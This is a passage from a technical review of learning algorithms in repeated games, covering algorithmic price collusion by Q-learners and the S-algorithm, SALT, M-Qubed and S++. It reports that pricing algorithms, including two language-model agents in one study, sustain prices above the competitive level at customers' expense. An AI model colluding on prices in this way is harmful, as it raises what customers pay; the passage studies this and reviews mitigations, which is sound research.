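The strongest new evidence comes from computing the best possible reply to each trained partner. Although a one-round price cut was unprofitable against the same partner, a planned sequence of prices could raise a firm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained five pairs until their policies stopped changing, as in the original study, and the average gain was still 10.4%.

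This seems to contradict the 2020 finding that, in the main setting, about half the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium and firms gave up only 0.2% of their profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier test let a firm change its price only once before returning to its old policy. This fits the 2020 paper's description of solving a system of linear equations, since the equations would be nonlinear if the firm could choose its best price in every later round. Even if a firm can't gain from any one-time change along the usual path, it may still gain from a longer series of changes. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, even a player who plans ahead can't gain by departing from Pavlov when γ is above 0.5.

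Two of the other tests are harder to interpret. In one, most of the trained algorithms undercut a new partner that would have cooperated until the first price cut and then punished it forever. In the other, algorithms from different pairs met, and an index that is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. These tests show that the algorithms didn't learn a strategy they could use against anyone, but the original partner's response may still have had an effect, since an algorithm trained with one partner has little experience of the situations another creates.

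The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the original claim. The learned responses make a simple price cut unprofitable, but they don't protect high prices against a firm that works out its best plan. Prices stay high partly because the algorithms stop exploring before they find such a plan.

Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition. Calvano and colleagues use the word only for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Banchio and Mantegazza prefer a broader definition, which includes any systematic process that gives firms reasons to keep prices high, even if the algorithms have no memory of their rivals' past actions.

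### Who pays for the cooperation

Mutual cooperation is efficient in the prisoner's dilemma because the two players are the only people in the model. In a market, firms that cooperate on price gain at their customers' expense. The one-shot Nash price in the price model is about 1.47, and the average price in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's trained pairs was about 1.78, so customers paid about 20% more than they would have under competition.

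We can calculate from the model's demand formula that the two firms together earn about 0.20 more per round, while their customers lose about 0.27. The loss is larger than the gain because some customers stop buying. The outcome is better for both firms but inefficient when customers are counted too, and the learning rules that produce it cannot take customers into account.

Calvano and colleagues also studied how firms with different costs divide the gains. Unequal costs lowered the average profit gain, but only from 85% to 71% in the most unequal case. The higher-cost firm got a disproportionate share of the gains. The firms would have earned more in total if the lower-cost firm had sold more, but that would have left the other with little.

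Evidence from real markets is consistent with harm to customers, though it doesn't identify the mechanism. Assad and colleagues, cited by Bertrand and colleagues, studied German petrol stations and found that pricing software raised profit margins only where several competitors used it.

High prices may be less likely when firms use different kinds of algorithm. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents based on language models converged on an average price of 1.80. When such an agent faced a Q-learner, the lower of the two prices was about 1.51 (2% above the competitive level) if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 (8% above) if it was still learning. There were only ten runs of each kind, with at most 1,000 rounds, which is very little time for a Q-learner.

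Designers can also change the rewards that algorithms learn from. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, add a penalty that should eliminate equilibria based on threats of punishment. The penalty substantially reduced collusion in simulated price and quantity competition, including among algorithms that use neural networks to set prices. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right that such threats don't sustain the high prices, the penalty must work at least partly for another reason.

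## Aspiration learning and Q-learning on the same games

Aspiration learners and Q-learners can both learn to cooperate, but the evidence so far comes from different games, and some of the Q-learners could see their rivals' actions. A direct comparison must give both rules the same games and the same information. One research group ran most of the direct tests, and Crandall and Goodrich's October 2008 report covers the widest range of games. In these tests, all players in a game use the same rule, and each keeps its own aspiration or estimates and sees only its own actions and payoffs, with a few exceptions noted below.

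### The S-algorithm

Stimpson and Goodrich adapted Karandikar and colleagues' rule to games with any number of players and actions. The result is now called the S-algorithm, for "satisficing":

- If the last payoff was at least ρ, the player repeats its action.
- Otherwise, it picks one of its actions at random, all with equal probability.
- The aspiration moves toward the payoff as usual, with step size β.

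Crandall's *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games* (2005) lists three differences from the 1998 rule: aspirations have to start high, they never tremble, and there is no separate inertia. Some inertia remains because the random choice includes the action the player just used. The size of the shortfall no longer affects the chance of switching, so a player whose payoff is 0.01 below its aspiration is as likely to switch as one whose payoff is 3 below.

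Suppose two such players start the running prisoner's dilemma with aspirations of 4, the highest payoff, and β = 0.01. At first, only a lone defector is satisfied, and never for long, because its partner keeps changing actions. The players average 1.75 in this phase, so their aspirations take about 60 rounds to fall to 3. Mutual cooperation then satisfies both players. They find it after another eight to ten rounds on average and, without trembles, never leave it. They are unlikely to settle on mutual defection because both aspirations would have to fall to 1, and the players average about 1.6 while they search.

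Crandall tested this in a prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4. In all 50 trials the S-algorithm learned mutual cooperation, while Q-learners without memory learned mutual defection.

### A dilemma with more players and actions

Stimpson and Goodrich also designed a larger version of the prisoner's dilemma, the multi-agent social dilemma. Each of N players has M units of some resource and decides how many to contribute to a group goal, keeping the rest for itself. A player's payoff is

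(average contribution − k × own contribution) / (M(1 − k)),

where k lies between 1/N and 1 and measures how much a player values the units it keeps. If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 1. If nobody contributes, each gets 0. Contributing nothing is always best for the individual, so zero contributions are the only Nash equilibrium. With N = 2, M = 1 and k = 2/3, this is the running prisoner's dilemma with 1 subtracted from every payoff and the result divided by 2.

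For example, with N = 3, M = 2 and k = 0.5, a player who contributes both units while the others contribute nothing gets −1/3, and one who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything gets 4/3. The average payoff always equals the share of all units that the players contribute, so it also measures how much they cooperate.

The main test of Q-learning used M = 1, so each player either cooperated or defected. The Q-learners had no memory and used α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. For each number of players, the researchers ran 200 games of 10,000 rounds, drawing k at random each time. Crandall and Goodrich report about 40% cooperation with two players, 35% with three and 20% with ten. Most groups ended up defecting, but a few learned mutual cooperation.

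The two-player figure may combine very different games. With two players, the dilemma is equivalent to Banchio and Mantegazza's shared pool with a multiplier of 1/k, and their Q-learners learned to defect only when the multiplier was low. An average over random values of k would hide such a difference between low and high multipliers.

The decline with more players probably occurs because partners react less to a defection. When k is halfway between its limits, a lone defector gets 2 however many players there are. Its defection lowers the payoff of a single partner by 2, but that of each of nine partners by only about 0.22. The nine therefore have little reason to change their behavior, and the defector keeps its gain. Bendor and colleagues made the same point about large groups of aspiration learners.

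The S-algorithm did much better in small groups. With β = 0.01 and initial aspirations above 1, two players usually learned to cooperate fully. When they had more actions, they sometimes settled on a slightly worse outcome. For example, if M = 10 and k = 0.6, one player may contribute 10 units and the other 9, for payoffs of 0.875 and 1.025 respectively. This satisfies both if the first player's aspiration has fallen a little further than the second's. In *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining?*, Stimpson and Goodrich accordingly found that the Nash bargaining solution, which here means that everyone contributes fully, was the most likely efficient outcome when players started with similar aspirations.

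Adding players was more damaging. With ten players and a moderate number of actions, the average payoff fell towards 0.5, which is what players would get by contributing at random. Even with only two actions, ten players choosing at random all cooperate in one round out of 1,024 on average. As they keep missing full cooperation, their aspirations fall and other outcomes become acceptable. At k = 0.55, when nine players cooperate and one defects, the cooperators get about 0.78 each, so the group can settle there once the cooperators' aspirations have dropped that far. At β = 0.01 this drop takes about 60 rounds, so players choosing at random have only about a 5% chance of reaching full cooperation first.

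Slower updating helps, but large groups need much slower updating than small ones. Crandall and Goodrich (2004), in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, proved that the S-algorithm reaches a nearly efficient outcome with a probability as close to one as desired if β is small enough, aspirations start high enough, and early play doesn't exclude all such outcomes. In the proof, whenever a suitable outcome is available, the chance that n players with m actions each will reach one in that round is at least 1/mⁿ. For a 99% chance of success, two players with two actions each need about 16 such rounds, but ten players need about 4,700, so β would have to be about 300 times smaller for the larger group. This is a worst-case bound, and many games are easier.

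### Five two-player games

Crandall and Goodrich also compared the rules in several two-player games. In the table, the first letter is the row player's action and the first number is the row player's payoff.

| Game | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 100, 100 | −125, 75 | 75, −125 | 50, 50 |
| Chicken | 86, 86 | 57, 100 | 100, 57 | 29, 29 |
| Battle of the sexes | 25, 25 | 75, 100 | 100, 75 | 50, 50 |
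| Tricky game | 0, 100 | 100, 67 | 33, 0 | 67, 33 |

The fifth game, Shapley's game, has three actions for each player. Of the nine combinations, three give the row player 100 and the column player 0, three do the reverse, and three give both players 0. Whatever one player does, the other has one action that wins, one that loses and one that leaves both with 0.

Each rule played each game in 50 runs of 200,000 rounds, and the results are averages over the last 10,000 rounds. The S-algorithm used β = 0.01, and each player's aspiration started at its highest possible payoff. The Q-learners had no memory. Their exploration probability started at 0.2 and reached zero after about 3,300 rounds, and their step size also shrank.

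| Game | Nash bargaining solution | S-algorithm | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 100 each | 100 each | 50 each |
| Chicken | 86 each | 86 each | Usually 100 and 57 |
| Battle of the sexes | 87.5 each, by alternating | 100 and 75 | 100 and 75 |
| Tricky game | 100 and 67 | Usually 100 and 67 | Usually less |
| Shapley's game | 50 each, by taking turns | About 33 each | About 50 each |

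**Stag hunt.** Both rules give the two players equal payoffs, but the payoffs under Q-learning are half as large as under aspiration learning. Action A has a higher expected payoff than B only if the partner chooses A more than 87.5% of the time. Against a partner who chooses at random, A averages −12.5 and B averages 62.5, so a Q-learner comes to prefer B early on. Once both players prefer B, trying A alone lowers a player's payoff by 175.

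The S-algorithm doesn't compare the average payoffs of the two actions. With an aspiration close to 100, a player can't be satisfied by B, so it keeps trying both actions. The aspirations take about 40 rounds to fall to 75, and in that time two players choosing at random will almost certainly choose A together at least once, after which they keep choosing it.

In Chicken, the best reply to A is B and the best reply to B is A, so Q-learners tend to settle on an unequal outcome in which one player gets 100 and the other 57. (The 2008 text gives the lower payoff as 50, but the payoff table has 57.) This outcome is still efficient, but it is less fair than 86 each and has a lower average payoff, 78.5.

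Two S-algorithm players can't settle on an unequal outcome unless one player's aspiration falls to 57. Random play averages 68, so aspirations usually stay above 57 as they fall below 86, and both players will accept choosing A together well before they will both accept an unequal outcome.

**Battle of the sexes.** Under both rules, the players coordinate efficiently and average 87.5, but one gets 100 and the other 75 for the rest of the game. If both start with the same aspiration, each has the same chance of getting 100, so they are equal only in expectation. An S-algorithm player gets the lower payoff if its aspiration happens to fall to 75 at the right moment, and after that it has no reason to change.

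Occasional trembles would let the players trade places. In a similar game, Crandall and Goodrich (2004) tested a version in which a player's aspiration, once settled, jumps above the player's highest payoff about once in 1,000 rounds. The players settled on each of the two good outcomes half the time, which matches the equal shares that Chasparis and colleagues proved for common-pool games. The turns are also long, because such a tremble by either player happens only about every 500 rounds.

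No combination of actions in the **tricky game** is a Nash equilibrium. The efficient outcome pays the row player 100 and the column player 67, but the column player can get 100 by changing its action, which leaves the row player with 0. The row player then changes its action too, and best replies cycle. S-algorithm players usually settle on the efficient outcome, because a column player whose aspiration has fallen to 67 keeps its action.

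In Shapley's game, no outcome pays both players more than zero, so S-algorithm players never settle while both have positive aspirations. When one player wins, it repeats its action and the other chooses at random among its three actions. The next round is equally likely to be won by the same player, by the other player or by neither. The same is true after a round without a winner, when both choose at random. A third of rounds therefore pay neither player, and each player averages 33.

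The Q-learners average 50 each, so somebody wins in nearly every round. Crandall and Goodrich describe them as taking turns exploiting each other for long periods while their policies slowly change. The loser switches actions only when its estimate for its current action drops below its estimate for another, and the winner keeps winning until then. The long-run shares are equal, but the players do not alternate as the Nash bargaining solution would require. The result also shows a general weakness of the S-algorithm, which can learn only to repeat a single action and so can't learn a compromise in which players take turns.

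### When one player is satisfied too early

High aspirations help players hold out for a good outcome, but one player may stop searching while the other still has too high an aspiration. Crandall and Goodrich designed the security game to show this.

| | Column player chooses a | Column player chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses A** | 88, 50 | 88, 25 |
| **Row player chooses B** | 25, 100 | 100, 75 |

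Both players would be better off at (B, b) than at (A, a). But if both start with aspirations of 100, (B, b) can't satisfy the column player until its aspiration has fallen to 75. Action A satisfies the row player once its aspiration has fallen to 88, whatever the column player does. At β = 0.01, the row player's aspiration reaches 88 in about 40 rounds on average, while the column player's would need more than 200 to reach 75. The row player soon tries A and never leaves it, so (B, b) can no longer occur and the column player can get at most 50.

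Q-learners reach the same outcome for a different reason. Action a always gives the column player a higher payoff than b, so the column player learns a, and the row player learns A, its best reply to a.

A small change in the payoffs can prevent this permanent lock-in. In Crandall's first version of the game, A always gave the row player 3.5. In the second, A gave 3.6 if the column player chose a and 3.5 if it chose b. After a few payoffs of 3.6, the row player's aspiration rises above 3.5. When the column player next tries b, the payoff is below that aspiration, so the row player starts searching again. The S-algorithm reached the efficient outcome more often in the second version than in the first, but Q-learning did not.

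In the preclusion game, neither player is permanently satisfied, but they still exclude the best outcome.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 91 | 91, 15 | 91, 0 |
| **B** | 15, 91 | 100, 100 | 45, 91 |
| **C** | 91, 45 | 91, 30 | 30, 91 |

Suppose both aspirations have fallen just below 91 and the players are at (C, a). The row player is satisfied with 91 and keeps playing C, while the column player searches until it finds c, which gives it 91. The column player then keeps playing c while the row player searches until it finds A. The column player then moves to a, the row player returns to C, and the cycle starts again. At every step, one player is satisfied and keeps playing an action that rules out (B, b), so they never reach the outcome that gives both of them 100.

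The aspiration learners can find (B, b) only before both aspirations fall below 91, which takes about 23 rounds at β = 0.01. Two players choosing at random hit (B, b) with probability 1/9 each round, so they miss it in all 23 rounds about 7% of the time. This fits the experiment, where 3 of the 50 pairs failed. A smaller β would give them more time. The Q-learners had much lower payoffs in this game.

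Crandall and Goodrich proved that every two-player game has some starting aspirations from which the S-algorithm, with slow enough updating, will probably reach a nearly efficient outcome. In the security game, aspirations just below 100 and 75 would work. Games with more players can lack such a starting point, but few do. Among random games with three players and two actions each, 2.6% lacked one when each player had only two possible payoffs, and 0.4% when each had ten. The researchers found no games with four or more actions that lacked one.

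### Where the starting aspirations come from

A good starting aspiration doesn't help players who can't identify it, so Crandall and Goodrich also tested starting aspirations chosen at random between each player's maximin value and its highest payoff. Random starts made little difference in stag hunt and chicken. In the tricky game, one of the 50 pairs settled on a worse outcome.

In the preclusion game, random starting aspirations usually failed. The maximin value is 30 for the row player and 45 for the column player, so in about 73% of pairs both aspirations would start below 91, and the players would almost immediately enter the cycle. In the security game, random starts sometimes helped, because the column player may start with an aspiration of 75 or less while the row player's aspiration is still above 88. So no simple choice of starting aspiration is best in every game, although starting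 at the highest payoff worked better in most of them.

But using the highest payoff requires more than minimal information. In the main comparison, the researchers gave this number to the players. Elsewhere in the 2008 report, players had to estimate it by choosing at random for a while before learning. The average payoff in a social dilemma with three players and three actions was then only about 0.85. The researchers attribute this to the players observing for different lengths of time, so that their aspirations were no longer similar when they started to fall. These players also updated up to five times as fast as those in the main comparison, which probably contributed.

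The S-algorithm also did substantially worse in stag hunt than a variant that learns where to set its aspirations. One possible cause is that a player finishes observing while its partner is still choosing at random. At the fastest updating speed in this test, the first player's aspiration could fall to 50 in about 20 rounds. Action B always gives a payoff of at least 50, so the player then stays with B, and its partner has to do the same.

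### Speed in random games

In 50 randomly generated two-player games with five actions each, S-algorithm players who started at their highest payoffs earned only slightly less than the Nash bargaining solution would give them. Those who started at random earned clearly less. With either start, the S-algorithm had settled in all 50 games after about 100 rounds, while Q-learning had not settled after 15,000.

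Part of this large difference comes from the experimenters' exploration schedule rather than the learning rules. The S-algorithm stops searching as soon as all players are satisfied, whereas the schedule made the Q-learners explore for over 3,000 rounds whatever happened. A faster schedule would have shortened the search but perhaps lowered payoffs. The S-algorithm has a similar trade-off, since Stimpson and Goodrich show that the time it needs is roughly proportional to 1/β.

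### How far the advantage extends

The tests are evidence of the S-algorithm's advantage mainly over Q-learners without memory. Stimpson and Goodrich also tried Q-learners that used everyone's last actions, or the others' total contribution, as the state in the social dilemma. These Q-learners need more than minimal information, and the added memory didn't significantly change how often they cooperated. But the runs in the main test lasted 10,000 rounds, while Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms typically needed 850,000 rounds to finish learning. Bertrand and colleagues' results show that starting estimates can determine whether players with memory learn to cooperate. The S-algorithm benefited from carefully chosen starting aspirations, but the Q-learner settings listed in 2008 don't include starting estimates.

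It is not entirely clear how the Q-learners explored. For what appears to be the same set of runs in the social dilemma, the 2003 paper describes softmax exploration, which makes actions with higher estimates more likely, while the 2008 report describes ε-greedy exploration. The researchers varied α and γ in that game and found similar results over a wide range, but they report only one setting in the other two-player games.

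All the payoffs were free of noise, which, as Crandall acknowledges, matters more for the S-algorithm than for Q-learning. Suppose two S-algorithm players are cooperating in the running prisoner's dilemma with aspirations of 3, and each measures its payoff with a small symmetric error. Half the measurements fall below 3, and after each of these the player has a 50% chance of switching to defection. Each player abandons cooperation in about a quarter of all rounds, however small the errors are. In a similar example under the basic aspiration rule, where small disappointments rarely lead to a switch, each player abandoned cooperation in one round in 200.

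The researchers were also testing their own algorithm on games they had partly designed. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2014) observe in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* that most performance claims in this field rest on small experiments.

Bouzy and Métivier (2010), in *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games*, independently compared the S-algorithm and Q-learning in a tournament of 12 algorithms. Each algorithm played all the others in randomly generated games with three actions per player. The S-algorithm came second and Q-learning ninth. In games where both players always received the same payoff, the S-algorithm came sixth and Q-learning tenth. These rankings partly reflect how well an algorithm does against very different opponents, so they can't confirm the results for two players using the same rule.

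The choice of Q-learner appears to matter. The Q-learner that came ninth had no memory and gave each new payoff less and less weight as the game went on. Bouzy and Métivier then gave Q-learning a constant step size, so that older payoffs counted for less, and used recent actions as its state. This version was among the three best algorithms in their later experiments. Crandall and colleagues also included stronger Q-learners in their 2011 tournament under minimal information. In stag hunt, a Q-learner with high starting estimates and a memory of its own last action averaged 0.78 across all partners, just ahead of two versions of the S-algorithm at 0.77.

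## Exploitation by opponents and algorithms that guard against it

Two players using the S-algorithm accept low payoffs for a while as they search for a good outcome. An opponent with no interest in cooperating can exploit this.

Suppose two players have long cooperated in the running prisoner's dilemma when one of them switches to defection for good. The other uses the S-algorithm with β = 0.01 and has an aspiration of 3. It now gets 0 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Neither payoff meets its aspiration, so it chooses at random. Its aspiration takes about 160 rounds to fall to 1, and it cooperates in about half of those rounds. Soon afterwards it defects, and because the payoff of 1 now meets its aspiration, it never cooperates again.

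The player loses about 80 in total compared with defecting from the start. At β = 0.001 it would lose about 800, so the slow updating that helps two S-algorithm players find good outcomes also gives a defector more time to exploit the player. A memoryless Q-learner reacts much faster. With α = 0.2, γ = 0 and estimates of 3 for cooperation and 1 for defection, five payoffs of 0 bring its estimate for cooperation down to 0.98. After that it cooperates only when it explores.

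In some games, an S-algorithm player could settle for less than its maximin value because its aspiration falls too far before it tries the right action. Crandall and Goodrich prove that updating the aspiration slowly enough makes this as unlikely as desired, if the aspiration starts at or above the player's maximin value and the opponent never changes its action.

### Pumping

An opponent that changes its action can exploit the player repeatedly. Crandall and Goodrich call this pumping and illustrate it with a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

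| | Column player chooses a | Column player chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses A** | 4, −4 | −9, 9 |
| **Row player chooses B** | 3, −3 | 2, −2 |

The row player uses the S-algorithm and can guarantee itself a payoff of 2 by always playing B. If its aspiration is below 2, it will keep playing B once it has tried it, so the column player must first raise that aspiration above 2. In this example, the column player can see the row player's aspiration and next action. The table shows one possible cycle at β = 0.1, starting when the row player is playing B with an aspiration of 2.10.

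| Round | Actions | Row player's payoff | Row player's aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, b | 2 | 2.10 → 2.09 |
| 2 | A, b | −9 | 2.09 → 0.98 |
| 3 | B, b | 2 | 0.98 → 1.08 |
| 4–10 | B, a | 3 each round | 1.08 → 2.08 |

The payoff of 2 in round 1 is below the row player's aspiration, so it chooses at random and picks A. (If it had picked B, the column player would have played b again and waited.) After losing 9, the row player returns to B. The column player then gives it 3 for seven rounds, which meets its aspiration and raises it above 2, so the cycle can begin again. The row player averages 1.6 per round.

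Slower updating reduces the loss. In each round, the aspiration changes by β times the gap between the payoff and the aspiration. The aspiration stays within the range of the payoffs, so over many rounds these changes nearly cancel out, and the average payoff must be close to the average aspiration. The column player can therefore profit only while the aspiration is below 2. At β = 0.01, a payoff of −9 lowers the aspiration by only about 0.11. The same cycle then takes 13 rounds, and the row player averages about 1.92. In Crandall and Goodrich's simulations, the average also approached 2 as β decreased.

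A third action can make the damage permanent.

| | Column player chooses a | Column player chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses A** | −9, 9 | 4, −4 |
| **Row player chooses B** | 3, −3 | 2, −2 |
| **Row player chooses C** | 1.8, −1.8 | 1, −1 |

The row player can still guarantee itself 2 by playing B. But if its aspiration falls below 1.8 and it tries C while the column player plays a, it will be content with 1.8. The column player can then stop pumping and play a forever. At β = 0.01, two payoffs of −9 in a row lower the aspiration from 2 to below 1.8. At β = 0.001 it takes 19 in a row, which is very unlikely before the row player tries B, although a pumping opponent can make unlimited attempts.

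An opponent can exploit the player without seeing its aspiration. Crandall and Goodrich had the S-algorithm play the three-action game for 100,000 rounds against WoLF-PHC, a variant of Q-learning that learns a probability for each action and adjusts faster when it is losing. WoLF-PHC saw only its own actions and payoffs. At β = 0.01, it learned to keep the S-algorithm's average payoff below 2, but at β = 0.001 the S-algorithm averaged more than 2. They caution that WoLF-PHC might also learn to exploit the slower player if it changed its own learning speed.

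### SALT

To guard against exploitation, Crandall and Goodrich designed SALT, short for "S-algorithm with learned trembles". It needs only minimal information, and works as follows:

1. The player chooses at random for a while and notes its payoffs. From these it estimates its highest payoff, its maximin value and its maximin action, which is the one that guarantees this value. It sets its aspiration slightly above the highest payoff.
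2. It follows the S-algorithm until its aspiration trembles.
3. At each tremble, it records its average payoff since the last one, along with the aspiration it had at the start of that period.
4. It uses these records to estimate how well each possible aspiration pays. Longer periods count for more, as do periods that began with a similar aspiration.
5. It picks a new aspiration, which can be about the maximin value or anything from just below its current aspiration to just above its highest payoff. Early choices are close to random, but later ones strongly favour the aspiration with the highest estimate.
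6. If the new aspiration is at or below the maximin value, the player plays its maximin action and keeps this value as its aspiration until the next tremble. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

The player also updates the estimates from step 1 during the game. An opponent can hide its most harmful action for a time, but the player learns of the danger when the opponent first uses it.

SALT trembles more often when it expects to gain from doing so. With typical settings, the probability of a tremble in any round is

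1/(20 + τ) × 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where τ is the number of trembles so far and x is τ × (best estimate − current aspiration − a small margin), divided by the difference between the highest payoff and the maximin value. Suppose a player in the running prisoner's dilemma has trembled 100 times, and its best estimate is 3. If it is cooperating with an aspiration of 3, it trembles about once in 1,000 rounds. If its aspiration has dropped to 2, it trembles about once in 120.

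Learned trembles also help when both players use SALT. In the security game, where two S-algorithm players get stuck because one is satisfied too early, the row player learned to tremble to an aspiration near 100 and the column player to one near 75. They then reached the outcome with payoffs of 100 for the row player and 75 for the column player. SALT came close to the Nash bargaining solution in all the two-player games tested except Shapley's game, but it learned more slowly than the S-algorithm. In social dilemmas with many players, it also needed a longer period of nearly random trembles to keep its payoffs high.

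### What the security theorem guarantees

Crandall and Goodrich prove that SALT's long-run average payoff will, with high probability, be no more than slightly below its maximin value in any repeated game with a fixed payoff table, whatever the opponents do. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- If the player averages less than its maximin value after trembling to some aspiration, its estimate for that aspiration is also below the maximin value.
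- The player trembles to its maximin value or below at least once.
- The chance that it chooses an aspiration whose estimate is clearly below the best one goes to zero.

In the proof, a player whose aspiration trembles to its maximin value then always plays its maximin action, so it earns at least that value and its estimate for that aspiration reflects this. If an opponent exploits the player at every higher aspiration, the other estimates all end up lower, and the player almost always chooses the maximin value. Pumping stops working because the player judges each aspiration by what the player earned with it over whole periods, so a few recent payoffs of 3 can't outweigh a long record of losses.

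However, the guarantee uses the maximin value for pure actions, which can be much lower than what a player could secure by randomizing. In the three-action game, a player who chooses A in one round out of 14 and B in the rest averages at least 2.14, while SALT's guarantee is about 2. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Either action can lose every time, so the theorem guarantees only the losing payoff.

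Exp3, an algorithm that also needs only minimal information, offers better protection. It chooses actions at random with probabilities that depend on their past payoffs, and in the long run it does about as well as the best single action would have done against the same moves by its opponents. But two Exp3 players learn to defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Crandall and Goodrich suggest having SALT switch to an algorithm like Exp3 instead of always playing the same maximin action.

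### Matches between different algorithms

This weakness showed in tests on 50 random zero-sum games with five actions per player and payoffs between −8 and 8. Over the last 10,000 of 200,000 rounds, SALT and the S-algorithm both lost small amounts to Exp3 and WoLF-PHC, though SALT lost slightly less. Both gained against Q-learning. The Q-learner had no memory and eventually stopped exploring, so it chose a single action until its estimates changed. Exp3 and WoLF-PHC can learn to randomize, which makes them harder to exploit.

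SALT did better in 50 random non-zero-sum games. It earned more than each opponent in head-to-head play. It also earned more against Q-learning, WoLF-PHC and the S-algorithm than each of those algorithms earned against itself. The only exception was Exp3, against which SALT earned marginally less than Exp3 earned against itself.

Crandall and Goodrich then simulated an evolving population in which SALT, the S-algorithm, WoLF-PHC, Q-learning and Exp3 started with equal shares. In each generation, they paired the players at random for 200,000 rounds, and the algorithms that earned more than average gained a larger share of the next generation. The table gives the shares after 1,000 generations.

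| Game | Final population |
|---|---|
| Random games | SALT 100% |
| Chicken | SALT 100% |
| Preclusion game | SALT 100% |
| Security game | SALT 100% |
| Stag hunt | SALT 90%, S-algorithm 10% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | S-algorithm 84%, SALT 16% |
| Tricky game | S-algorithm 90%, SALT 10% |
| Shapley's game | S-algorithm 98%, SALT 2% |
| Battle of the sexes | Q-learning 100% |

Where the S-algorithm beat SALT, the difference was small and came from the payoff SALT lost through its trembles. When the researchers removed the S-algorithm, SALT took over in all three of those games.

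In battle of the sexes, a player probably benefits from sticking with its preferred action. Against a partner who chooses at random, B averages 75 and A only 50, so a Q-learner soon prefers B. An S-algorithm partner can then get at most 75, by choosing A, and it keeps choosing A once its aspiration has fallen far enough. The Q-learner gets 100 from then on. Lowering its aspiration leads the S-algorithm to an efficient outcome, but one that gives its partner the larger payoff.

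In random games, no other algorithm could invade a population of SALT players. SALT could invade a population of Exp3 players only if each SALT player met another SALT player at least 10.16% of the time. These results depend on which algorithms take part, and the test included no Q-learner with memory.

### M-Qubed: Q-values with a limit on losses

Two other algorithms also protect themselves against exploitation, but they need more information than SALT.

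| Algorithm | What it needs to know | Can it learn to take turns? |
|---|---|---|
| SALT | Its own actions and payoffs | No, it can only settle on repeating one action |
| M-Qubed | Its own payoff table and everyone's actions | Yes, though one round of memory is not always enough |
| S++ | Both players' payoff tables and actions | Yes, it can choose plans that alternate between two outcomes |

*Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) describes M-Qubed as a balance between optimism, best replies and caution. Like other Q-learners with memory, M-Qubed uses the players' last actions as its state. It rescales its payoffs to between 0 and 1 and starts all its estimates at the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.95. These optimistic estimates keep the player searching, much as a high starting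 aspiration does.

M-Qubed normally takes the action with the highest estimate. If that estimate is no better than getting its maximin value in every round, it plays its maximin strategy instead, which may involve randomizing. It can calculate this strategy because it is given its own payoff table.

The player also tracks its total loss, which is how far its payoffs so far fall short of its maximin value. It follows a more cautious rule with probability (loss/L)¹⁰, where L is a fixed limit on the loss. This probability is 0.1% when the loss is half of L and 35% when it is nine-tenths of L. Once the loss reaches L, the player uses its maximin strategy forever.

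The expected total loss can therefore barely exceed L, however long the game lasts. In games where each player has two actions, L was between 200 and 400. If L is 300, the average loss after 30,000 rounds is at most about 0.01 per round. M-Qubed's guarantee is stronger than SALT's because it covers randomized strategies. In rock, paper, scissors, the researchers matched M-Qubed with an opponent that had access to its exact probabilities in every round. M-Qubed earned almost nothing at first, but after about 3,500 rounds its average payoff reached 0.5, the maximin value with randomization.

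Whether M-Qubed learns to take turns depends on how many past rounds it remembers. In the offset game, a player gets a payoff of 1 only if it picks its second action while the other picks its first, so the players have to alternate to share the gains. One round of memory is enough to represent this pattern, but two M-Qubed players did not reliably learn it until they could remember more. Longer memories slow learning because the number of states grows exponentially with memory length.

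Crandall and Goodrich ran tournaments of 17 algorithms in 12 two-player games, with 300,000 rounds per match. M-Qubed had the highest average payoff, 0.616, ahead of a similar learner with random starting estimates at 0.600. But in an evolving population playing the prisoner's dilemma, the S-algorithm ended up with 98.6% of the population and M-Qubed with 1.4%. M-Qubed also did badly in battle of the sexes, where the successful algorithms kept playing the action that could give them their highest payoff.

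In random games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, M-Qubed again came first, while the S-algorithm came 15th out of 16. But M-Qubed's share of an evolving population grew only while there were weak opponents to exploit. It lost a little in every match against strong opponents before it began to play cautiously, and it had almost died out after 1,000 generations.

Optimism contributed more to M-Qubed's success than caution did. A version with random starting estimates would have had almost no share of the population in random games with common or partly conflicting interests. Removing the maximin fallback mattered mainly in purely competitive games, where it halved M-Qubed's average share.

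### S++: aspirations that select whole strategies

In *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, Crandall (2014) studied algorithms that choose among ready-made strategies, aiming to learn to play well within a few rounds. One result was S++, which uses an aspiration level to choose a strategy instead of a single action.

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) explain S++ in *Cooperating with machines*. The algorithm first uses both players' payoffs to calculate several efficient plans, some of which alternate between two outcomes. For each of five selected plans, it has one strategy that plays its part in the plan and another that also punishes a partner who deviates, until the partner has lost whatever it gained by deviating. S++ can also choose from several other strategies, including its maximin strategy and one that learns a model of the partner.

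S++ chooses only among strategies that could yield a payoff at least as high as its aspiration. It follows one of them for several rounds, moves its aspiration toward the average payoff, and then keeps the strategy or picks another by the S-algorithm's rule.

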